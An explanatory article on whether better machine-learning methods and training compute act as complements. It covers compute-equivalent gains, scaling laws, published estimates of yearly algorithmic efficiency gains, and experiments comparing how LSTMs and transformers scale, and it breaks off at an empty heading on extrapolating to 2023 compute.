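# Do Better Algorithms Need More Compute? How Methods and Scale Combine in Machine Learning

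## What does it mean for methods and compute to be complements?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. How well the program performs depends on the data, the amount of calculation used in training (the compute), and the methods, meaning the design of the network and the recipe for training it. All three have improved together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year.

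When causes rise together, their effects are hard to separate, and people tend to credit one of them. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI (updated November 2026), concludes that "the story is dominated by scale." This fits the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit computation win in the long run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) describe an opposite tradition, which holds that algorithms improve much faster than hardware. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks using language models. It estimates that 56% of the time saved by newer models came from compute and 44% from algorithms, though the compute share is too imprecise to rely on (p ≈ 0.31).

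A split like that assumes that each input contributes separately and that the contributions add up. The assumption fails if a method helps only in large training runs, because removing either the method or the compute then removes most of the gain. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one raises what an extra unit of the other adds, and substitutes when more of one lowers it. Whether methods and compute are complements depends on which of several claims one means, and separating those claims takes some definitions and a little algebra.

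### Compute, loss and scaling laws

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Cheaper chips let the same budget buy more operations, but they account for only part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, while frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have also bought more chips and run them for longer.

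Loss measures a language model's performance, and a lower loss is better. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and its overall loss is the average of these values over text it did not see in training. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero.

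No model reaches zero loss on real text, because text has some intrinsic unpredictability, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes. Researchers call the lowest possible loss the irreducible loss and the part above it the reducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues set the irreducible loss at 1.9 for their web text, so a fall in loss from 2.9 to 2.4 removes about a sixth of the total loss but half of the reducible loss.

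Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers (the network design of 2017 that relates all positions of a sequence to each other at once) on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. One formula fitted all of these domains:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C the training compute, E the irreducible loss and a a constant. The power α is the scaling exponent. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law, and the term after E is a power law. Taking logarithms of the reducible part gives

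log(L − E) = log a − α × log C

which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The constant a sets its height and α its steepness. The line describes the best result available at each level of compute, so every point on it supposes a sensible model size and well-chosen settings.

The exponents are small. Henighan and colleagues found 0.19 for images of 8×8 pixels and 0.10 for images of 32×32. At an exponent of 0.10, ten times the compute removes about 21% of the reducible loss. Small differences in the exponent can greatly change the compute needed. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,000 times the compute at 0.10 and about 5,800 times at 0.08.

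### The compute-equivalent gain

The value of a new method is hard to judge from a gain of a few points on a mathematics test or a few hundredths of loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore expresses each improvement as the amount of extra training compute that would produce the same gain. The paper covers techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or a web browser.

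Researchers train two models with the same compute C, one using the old method as efficiently as possible and the other using the new technique. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new technique's better result. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the old method would need five times the compute to perform as well.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than 20-fold. This is only a lower bound because GPT-3 scored lower, and nobody knows how much larger it would have had to be to match Toolformer.

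Such a gain is always relative to an older method, the reference algorithm, and a badly tuned reference inflates it. The gain is also measured at a particular scale. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the paper that introduced the technique, and they warned that gains and scale might interact. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more. Gundlach and colleagues defined the gain as a function of compute, so a single number is its value at one level of compute.

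### A parallel shift and a steeper line

When reducible loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the old method and the new one each appear as a downward-sloping line. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the two lines. In the simple case, the new method lowers the line without changing its slope, so the distance is the same everywhere and the gain is constant, or scale-invariant.

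This was a reasonable default for some time. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) reported that better architectures and optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) changed the height of the line but not its exponent, although it plotted error against training data, not compute. A constant gain can still be large, because the lines are so shallow that a small drop in loss is equivalent to a much larger increase in compute. At an exponent of 0.10, a method that removes 5% of the reducible loss has the same effect as using 1.67 times as much compute.

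Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, contrasts this picture with one in which the new method also changes the line's slope. If the new line is steeper, the method is scale-dependent, meaning that its gain grows with compute as the two lines move apart.

The size of the effect follows from the two power laws. Let the old method's reducible loss be a_old × C^(−α_old) and the new method's a_new × C^(−α_new), with the same irreducible loss for both. Run the new method with compute C. The old method ties with it at the compute C′ for which

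a_old × C′^(−α_old) = a_new × C^(−α_new)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a_old/a_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old)

and dividing by C gives the gain:

g(C) = (a_old/a_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain does not depend on C and this is the parallel shift again. If α_new is larger, the gain grows without limit as C increases. If α_new is smaller, the gain shrinks, and a method that helps in small runs eventually hurts in large ones.

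A toy example, with invented numbers and arbitrary units of compute, shows how strong this can be. Suppose the old method has a reducible loss of C^(−0.08) and the new one has 1.2 × C^(−0.10). The new method has a worse constant but a slightly better exponent, and the formula becomes g(C) ≈ 0.102 × C^0.25.

| Compute C (toy units) | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new method | Gain g(C) |
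|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 0.692 | 0.757 | 0.3× |
| 10^4 | 0.479 | 0.478 | 1.02× |
| 10^8 | 0.229 | 0.190 | 10× |
| 10^12 | 0.110 | 0.076 | 100× |

At C = 10^2 the old method gets the same result with a third of the compute, so anyone who tested the new one only at that scale would reasonably drop it. The lines cross near C = 9,100, and beyond that point every 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. The hundredfold saving in the last row corresponds to a difference in loss of only 0.034, which would be easy to overlook in a table of results. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such lines to the transformer and its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time), and found that the transformer's line was steeper.

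Papers differ on which run's compute C refers to. In g(C), as in Davidson and colleagues' definition, C is the compute of the new method's run, while Gundlach and colleagues use C for the old method's compute. For the same pair of lines in the toy example, the gain at 10^12 is about 100× under the first convention and about 41× under the second.

The comparison also assumes that the models share an irreducible loss, E. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this loss comes from the data and should be the same for every model. When they fitted it separately for an LSTM and two transformers, it came out close to 1.9 each time, which supports this but doesn't prove it. Henighan and colleagues point out that reading E as the unpredictability of the data assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could model the data exactly. An older design might level off above the data's true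 irreducible loss. If a newer model got below that level, no amount of compute would let the older one match it, and the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value.

### Multiplying, growing and finding

In the weakest sense of "complements", methods and compute multiply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the conventional model, in which capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. The product is also known as effective compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation model of an economy under AI automation, uses effective compute as the main input to AI development and expresses A in effective FLOP per FLOP. The model is appealing because growth factors multiply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth in raw compute of about 4.5× a year with better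 training algorithms, and estimates that effective compute from pretraining, the main phase of training, grows more than 10× a year.

Under this model, whether methods and compute look like complements depends on the units used to measure the benefit. A method with a constant tenfold gain adds 900 units of effective compute to a run of 100 units and nine million to a run of one million, so by the economists' test the two are strong complements. In logarithms, effective compute is log A + log T, so the method adds the same amount to every run and there is no interaction. If the benefit is measured in loss, with a reducible loss of (A × T)^(−0.10), the method removes 0.13 in the small run and only 0.05 in the large one, and the two inputs look like substitutes. The claim that methods and compute are complements because they multiply is therefore true of effective compute, but it does not establish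 whether large developers get a bigger multiplier than small ones.

That requires a stronger claim, that the gain itself grows with compute. This claim does not depend on the scale used for performance, because g compares two runs that perform equally well, and runs with equal loss also have equal log loss, or equal values on any other scale that keeps the order. A measure that ranks models differently, such as a mathematics test instead of loss, can give a different g. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A represents methods and T represents compute, so better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. With T at 1,000, that further increase in A raises capability from 100,000 to one million.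 The interaction remains after taking logarithms.

If a method's gain grows with compute, a single effective-compute multiplier cannot describe it at every scale. In the toy example the multiplier is 10 at C = 10^8. Someone who measured it there and applied it everywhere would overstate the new method's effective compute tenfold at 10^4 and understate it tenfold at 10^12. The GATE paper acknowledges that its framework reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and does not capture how improvements vary across scales of computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues model capability as a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Their main estimate of progress lets only the height of that line change, but they also note that if the slope changes too, the capability gained at a given compute budget could be much greater for large budgets than for small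 ones.

One can still define effective compute for each run as g(C) × C, relative to a named reference algorithm. This definition restates the two curves correctly, but it no longer gives a multiplier that holds across scales. It can also mislead as a measure of invention. Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual estimate of A, capability divided by compute, to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists attribute to technology because measured inputs do not explain it. In the toy example, if a developer keeps the new method and scales from 10^8 to 10^12, A rises from 10 to 100 relative to the old method, even though nobody has invented anything in between.

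Epoch AI's Ho observes that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, cuts the compute needed to reach a capability the larger model already has, but does not let a developer with the same maximum budget go beyond that capability. Multiplying the budget by the measured saving would wrongly imply that it does.

Another claim, about research, is that finding good methods takes compute. People often make it alongside the claim that a method's gain grows with scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, connects the two by arguing that a constant gain shows up at any scale, so one test is enough, whereas a varying gain calls for tests at many scales. It adds that the larger the run, the more clearly the new method beats a well-tuned old one. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility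 of algorithms that perform worse in small runs but would win if scaled up, like the new method in the table.

Still, either claim can be true without the other. Research can use a lot of compute even when every gain is constant, because most ideas fail and each one needs a trial. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Conversely, a gain that grows with compute can be detectable in small runs. Between C = 10^2 and C = 10^3 in the toy example, reducible loss falls by 17% with the old method and 21% with the new one. The new method is worse at both points, but a researcher who compared slopes rather than levels could predict the crossing from these small runs.

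But the whole forecast depends on a difference of about four percentage points, and a poor choice of learning rate (the size of the training procedure's adjustments) or a wrong guess at the irreducible loss could easily cause a larger error than that. Gundlach and colleagues caution that in their own small runs, better settings for either network might narrow the gaps they measured or even change the slopes.

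## How much more efficient has training become in vision and language?

A compute-equivalent gain compares one new method with one old one. Researchers have turned such comparisons into a rate of progress in two ways. Some train older and newer models to the same level of performance and compare how much compute they need. This measures progress directly, but only for a few models at one level of performance. Others collect published results for many models and fit an equation that relates performance to compute and publication date. This covers far more models, but the result depends on the form of the equation. Researchers have usually chosen a form that assumes a year of progress benefits small and large training runs equally.

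### Training to a fixed target

AlexNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012 with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) studied how much less compute later networks need to match it. Their own copy of AlexNet put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained open-source versions of later networks and noted when each first reached that accuracy. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs.

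By 2019 a network called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per epoch. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year. Hernandez and Brown gave no confidence interval, but their checks show that the 44-fold estimate is uncertain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. Lowering the learning rate smoothly during training, instead of in steps, often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks two- to fourfold while hardly changing their final accuracy.

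Measuring progress against a low, fixed target shows how much less compute an existing capability now needs, without assuming a scaling law. It cannot show how much compute 2012 methods would have needed to reach 2019 accuracy, which is the question at the frontier. It also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, because the measurement starts with AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown thought that such first achievements probably involve larger efficiency gains than they could measure. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

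The test also misses any advantage of scale-dependent methods that appears only in large runs. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so a network that matches it with 44 times less compute needs only about 10^16 FLOP. The better the new methods are, the smaller the runs in which the test compares them. In the previous section's toy example, the new method's measured gain would be 2% with an easy target and a hundredfold with a hard one.

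Hernandez and Brown did try a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. This is evidence against a strong dependence on the target, although they called the check shallow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the target mattered a lot at the top of the range. Counting only a network's single best guess, they estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. The last figure is a poor measure of how fast methods improved. Early networks might need any amount of compute to match the accuracy of the best recent ones, so if the target is hard enough, nearly all progress will appear to come from methods.

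Researchers have also measured efficiency gains in language against fixed targets. Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer of 2017 needed 61 times less training compute than a 2014 design to reach the same performance in machine translation. More recently, the NanoGPT speedrun has challenged the public to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used the contest's records to estimate progress since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. With data and model size fixed, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Adding a rough allowance for better data, and better use of it, raises this to about 2.2, but the allowance relies on uncertain accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

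The contest's main track allows only about 124 million active parameters, so AlexNet's limitation applies to it even more strongly. Gundlach notes that the contest does not capture scale-dependent effects, and that its founder expects some of the winning tricks not to work in larger models.

### Fitting an equation to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate avoids a single target. They gathered more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers from the papers that introduced them, with at most three from any paper, so that each method appears at a scale its developers thought suitable. They then modelled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with effective compute and one with effective data. The compute curve depends on

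α₁ + α_year × (Year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

Each year adds α_year to this sum, regardless of how much compute the network used. Dividing α_year by α_compute gives the increase in log compute that would have the same effect. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months (95% interval 3.55 to 25.4 months), which is an efficiency gain of 2.5× per year (1.4× to 10×).

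The interval is wide because there is little data. Erdil and Besiroglu report that very different parameter values fit almost equally well, and that they had to add prior assumptions to keep the estimates for data realistic. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models for each year, and they warn that their result is not evidence that the pace was constant.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, carried the approach over to text. They assembled results for over 400 language models on collections of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. About 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, had the information they needed. They started from a scaling law that separates model size from data:

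L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and E the irreducible loss, while A, B, α and β are constants. Progress enters through "effective" quantities, which grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

The constants α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which methods make parameters and data go further. Ho and colleagues put N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D, and fitted the result to the published losses. Training a language model takes roughly 6ND operations, so

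effective compute = 6ND × exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀))

The exponential contains the date and two constants but neither N nor D, so the multiplier is assumed not to depend on scale. Two models published on the same day get the same multiplier, even if one took 10^15 FLOP to train and the other 10^23. The exponents α and β are also the same for every design, whether LSTM or transformer. Progress is therefore modeled as the parallel shift described in the previous section, which grows steadily over time.

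Ho and colleagues chose the constant shift partly because it gives a single, easily interpreted rate. They also tried equations with other kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, and these predicted the losses of held-out models about as well.

At that rate, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7× efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its range of two to six on this interval. Pooling the ten best-performing equations gives a similar halving time of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

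Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Because the gains compound, this number depends heavily on the period and the halving time. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, it falls by a factor of about 20,000 in ten years and about 7,400 in nine. Over ten years, the slow and fast ends of the interval for the halving time give factors of about 340 and about 100 million.

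Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. They did not see a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in their data, though they would hardly expect to, since early researchers rarely trained very large models. They worried specifically that the benefit of an innovation may depend on scale. Some innovations, such as particular tokenizers (rules for cutting text into tokens), may stop helping as models grow. Recent innovations may help little or not at all in small runs, where older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer. They found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

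The date term can also capture gains that come from increasing scale. Forethought describes how one scale-dependent innovation, used in larger and larger training runs, can look like a steady flow of new ones. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute every six months, which would multiply the gain in the earlier toy example by 1.4 each year. An equation in which efficiency depends only on the date may count some of that increase as new progress.

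### Selection bias

A different objection concerns who trains the large models. In Ho and colleagues' equation, every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, drops that assumption and works out the consequences. To keep the algebra short, he looks only at data and sets the irreducible loss to zero. Taking logarithms, the true relationship is then

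ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ε

where ε says how much better a developer's methods are than the trend for that year. The rate of progress is β_year/β, the growth in log data that one year of better methods can replace. The researcher sees L, D and Y but not ε. If ε had nothing to do with D, this would only add noise. But developers choose how much data and compute to use after small experiments have shown them how good their methods are.

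Suppose developers with better methods train on less data because they can beat their competitors without more. The models trained on the most data then tend to use weaker methods, and their losses are higher than expected for that much data. As a result, the fitted β is too small and understates the effect of data. Datasets also grew over the years while losses fell. Because the fit attributes too little of that fall to data, it attributes too much to the date, and β_year is too large. Both errors raise the estimated rate. If the developers with the best methods instead use the most data, for example because they are good at data engineering, both errors reverse and the estimate is too low.

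Whitfill's formula for the bias can be rearranged to give the estimated rate directly:

estimated rate = (r − κg)/(1 + κ)

Here r is the true rate, g the yearly growth of log data, and κ the average change in ε for each unit of log data above the trend. If κ is −0.2, a developer who uses twice the usual amount of data has methods about 13% less efficient than usual. When the true gain is 1.57× a year (r = 0.45) and datasets grow 2.2× a year (g = 0.8), this modest link raises the estimate to 2.1× a year. With κ at +0.2, the estimate is 1.3×.

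Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. With a correlation of −0.5 between log data and hidden quality, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93%, and with a correlation of +0.5 it appeared as 16.5%. He cautions against taking these exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much hidden quality varies.

The sign of the real correlation is unknown, but one comparison offers a hint. Experiments that hold methods fixed while varying the data put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the fitted β is nine times too small, the estimated rate is about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole headline figure would cut progress from 2.7× a year to about 12% a year. The correction is probably too large, since Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the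 low β to the scale of the models in their dataset. Still, the error could be large enough to weaken the case for any precise figure, and Whitfill expects the same problem in almost every estimate from published results. To address it, he prefers experiments in which the researchers set the compute or the methods themselves.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Later estimates use newer models and replace text prediction with benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It models capability as a straight-line function of log compute, where the slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute and the intercept b measures the quality of a model's methods and data.

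Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, which avoids some of the confusion between compute and methods that Whitfill describes. But they had enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. Using the average k, they found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6× a year. The figure is 4× with k from Llama 2 alone and 20× with the lower k from Llama 3.1, because a lower k means that less of the improvement came from compute and more from methods. Their full range is 1× to 50×.

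*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) accounts for differences between developers directly. It uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. Its equation includes a level of efficiency for each major developer and, for each of three periods, a level shared by all developers. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At equal compute, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for models from the first, so the shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency grew roughly 3.5× a year.

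The 7.5× estimate is uncertain. Nearly all of the gain came between the first and second periods, with none after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only about 2.2×, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the value of extra compute changed over time, as it should if newer methods gain more from scale, and found no significant change. Such tests are rare in this kind of data, but this one covers only two and a half years.

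They found much faster progress away from the frontier. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute that reached a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period, and it fell nearly 8,000-fold once they included smaller developers. These declines measure catching up, meaning how soon someone can reproduce a known capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is how much more today's best methods achieve with a large compute budget than older methods would. Nobody measures this directly, because it would require training with old methods at frontier scale.

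Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew this distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and estimated the speed of catching up. He set thresholds five points apart on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The median of these lines gives a 16× saving in compute per year. An average weighted by his own judgement gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

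The individual lines range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3. A week after its release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less compute, but as Scher notes, nobody developed a tenfold saving in that week. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that a few inefficient models such as Grok 3 drove the result. Scher removed the two models Shah had named, which left the median at 16× and lowered the average to 44×, and Shah withdrew that criticism. He still thought the method overstated progress, but agreed that 3× a year is too low for catching up. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

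In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, lead author on both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed all this evidence and called it "pretty shoddy". He accepted that Whitfill's objection might be devastating for his own earlier work. Recalculated with updated data, the 2024 study still gives about 3× a year, but its interval has widened to between 1.5× and 64×. His best guess for all training, including the phases after the main run, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

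### Why the estimates disagree

Put into the same units, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy, fitted equation | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Gundlach | Small language model at a fixed loss, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | none given |
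| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, progress shared by all developers | about 3.5× | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catching up on a benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× around his overall guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2–50× |

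The estimates differ partly because they measure performance differently. Predicting Wikipedia text is a stable task, whereas developers can aim their data and training at the skills that popular benchmarks test. Using the same method for both, Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 7.5× on MMLU-Pro and 11× on a set of hard mathematics problems. Scher's index includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Old models therefore look worse on it than they did on the tests of their day, which makes the measured gain larger.

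Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability more than the compute needed to reach a new one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. The Rosetta Stone estimate leaves out models known to be distilled. Scher includes them, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Including them makes sense when estimating how soon others can copy a capability, but it would inflate an estimate of how fast the frontier can move.

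Ho and colleagues' 2024 study leaves out the gains from post-training, the further training that follows the main run and teaches a model, for instance, to reason at length before it answers. Scher's scores include those gains, but his compute figures mostly omit the compute that post-training uses, so recent models appear to have needed less than they did. He thinks the omission is below 10% for most of the models he used, though he names Grok 4 as one with a lot of post-training. His figures also leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. Developers rarely publish how much compute post-training takes, so nobody can yet correct for it reliably.

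Some of the agreement among the lower figures is also weaker than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months: Ho and colleagues' estimate, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the 3× a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure, however, comes from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. That price may well fall along with the cost of training, but the two are separate quantities.

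More recent work has not narrowed the range. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) quoted gains of 3× to 60× a year. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compared Ho and colleagues' result, 2.7× a year, with the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' experimental study. That study accounted for a total gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, of which scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of about 2,700. The remaining 2.6× amounts to 9% a year.

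## Does the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow with compute?

Instead of training an outdated design at frontier scale, researchers can train it and the new design at several smaller sizes and compare the slopes of their scaling lines. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer is the natural test case. Measured in logarithms, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gain they can account for between 2012 and 2023 to this switch.

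An LSTM keeps all it retains of the text so far in a fixed number of values, called its state, which it updates after each token. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and uses attention to draw on whichever ones help to predict the next. It can also process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which saves time on modern chips. This speedup does not count towards a compute-equivalent gain because the number of operations stays the same.

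### Early comparisons in text and speech

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. Loss also fell faster along the stretch in larger models, which suggests that they make better use of a long context. If so, the transformer's advantage on later tokens should grow with model size. This is only indirect evidence about compute, because the paper compared the two designs at equal numbers of parameters and fitted no compute scaling law for the LSTM.

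A year later, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared the slopes directly for speech, using 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in homes. Its models predicted how the sound would continue, and differed only in whether an LSTM or a transformer processed the sound so far. The reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving it therefore took 63.5 times as much compute with the LSTM and 33.7 times as much with the transformer. Both curves levelled off at the same irreducible loss, 0.306, which supports treating that loss as a property of the data.

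The LSTM was the better model at small sizes. Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to become more efficient with size "as these trends continue", so its eventual lead over the LSTM was a projection. They also describe a single learning-rate schedule for all their models, which may suit one design better than the other.

### Training both designs on the same text

Gundlach and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for language. They trained three families of models on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages:

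- a modern transformer;
- a 2017-style transformer, which reverses four later refinements, including changes to the activation function and to how the network encodes word order;
- an LSTM with a single layer, based on a strong recipe from 2017.

The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models used the same tokenizer and a sequence length of 128 tokens.

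For each design, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short trial runs on 5% of the usual data. They then fitted a curve relating the best learning rate to model size, and used it to set the rate for the full runs. They also removed dropout from the LSTM recipe. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising the data. Without dropout, a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

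Each full run used 40 training tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest loss that any model in a family had reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upward:

| Design | Reducible loss | Extra compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | about 31,000× |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) | about 2,400× |
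| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) | about 1,700× |

The last column is calculated from the rounded exponents. The two transformers have nearly the same slope, and the LSTM's is much shallower, so most of the change in slope came with the switch to the transformer rather than with later refinements to it.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 levels of compute gives a gap of about 77×. Other estimates for that period are similar. Ho and colleagues attribute a gain of about 60× to the transformer in their study of published models, and Hernandez and Brown found 61× for machine translation. These estimates make 77× plausible, but each is a single number, so neither shows that the gain grows with compute.

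The models in this experiment were weak. A reducible loss of 2.5 corresponds to a total loss of 4.4, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 80.

The directly measured range is also narrow. By the usual estimate of 6ND operations, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, so the LSTM's line is fitted to roughly a tenfold range of compute. Across that range, the modern transformer's gain, calculated from the rounded fits, roughly doubles from about 7× to 14×. By the same fits, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a reducible loss of 2.5, so even the 29× figure depends on extending the LSTM's line beyond its data.

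### Extrapolating to 2023 compute

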